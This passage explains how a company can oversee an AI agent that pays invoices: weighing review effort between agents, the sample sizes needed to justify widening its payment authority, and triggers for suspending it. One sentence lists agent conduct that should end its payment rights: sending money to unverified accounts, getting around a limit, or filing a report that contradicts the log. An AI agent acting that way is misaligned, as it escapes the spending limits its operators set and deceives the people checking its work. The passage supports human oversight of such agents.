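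The choice of agent also affects how much work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a company processing 10,000 invoices a month, that difference would mean 960 extra reviews each month. Companies choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

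### Widening or withdrawing the agent's authority

The manufacturer should change one limit at a time, using evidence about the invoices that the change would affect. Suppose it wants the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000 alone. A check on one of these costs $4 worth of time and catches 75% of errors, and an error costs $2,000. The check stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

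$$\frac{4}{0.75 \times 2{,}000} \approx 0.27\%$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the company needs to rematch about 1,120 randomly chosen invoices between $1,000 and $5,000 from scratch and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 1,780 invoices. The 300 error-free invoices that ruled out a rate of 1% would not be enough. Rematching 1,120 invoices at $4 each costs about $4,500. If there are 800 such invoices a month, dropping the check saves $3,200 a month in checking time, which covers the cost of the test in under two months.

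The same approach doesn't work for changed bank details, because forged requests may arrive only a few times a year. The company could test the agent with its own forgeries, but a fraudster may try something the company didn't think of. A phone call takes little time, so the company should probably keep that check permanently.

Withdrawing authority should take less evidence than granting it. The company can decide in advance that the agent must stop making payments if it even once sends money to an unverified account, gets around a limit or gives a report that contradicts the log. It can also set a statistical trigger. If software leaves errors in 0.4% of the small invoices that the agent pays alone, a random monthly sample of 300 will contain about one. Five or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100, so the company should suspend these payments until it knows the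 reason.

The company should also reduce the agent's authority if the reviewers get worse, even if the agent is as accurate as before, because it set the agent's limits on the assumption that people would catch three-quarters of the errors. If reviewers catch only 12 of 40 planted errors, the 95% interval is about 18% to 45%, well below the earlier 60% to 86%. Until they again catch about three-quarters, the company can lower each reviewer's workload or have a second person check the larger payments.

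A new version of the model should go back to the trial rules, because the old samples came from the previous version. The payments manager should be able to impose any of these restrictions the same day, but raising a limit can wait for the next monthly sample.
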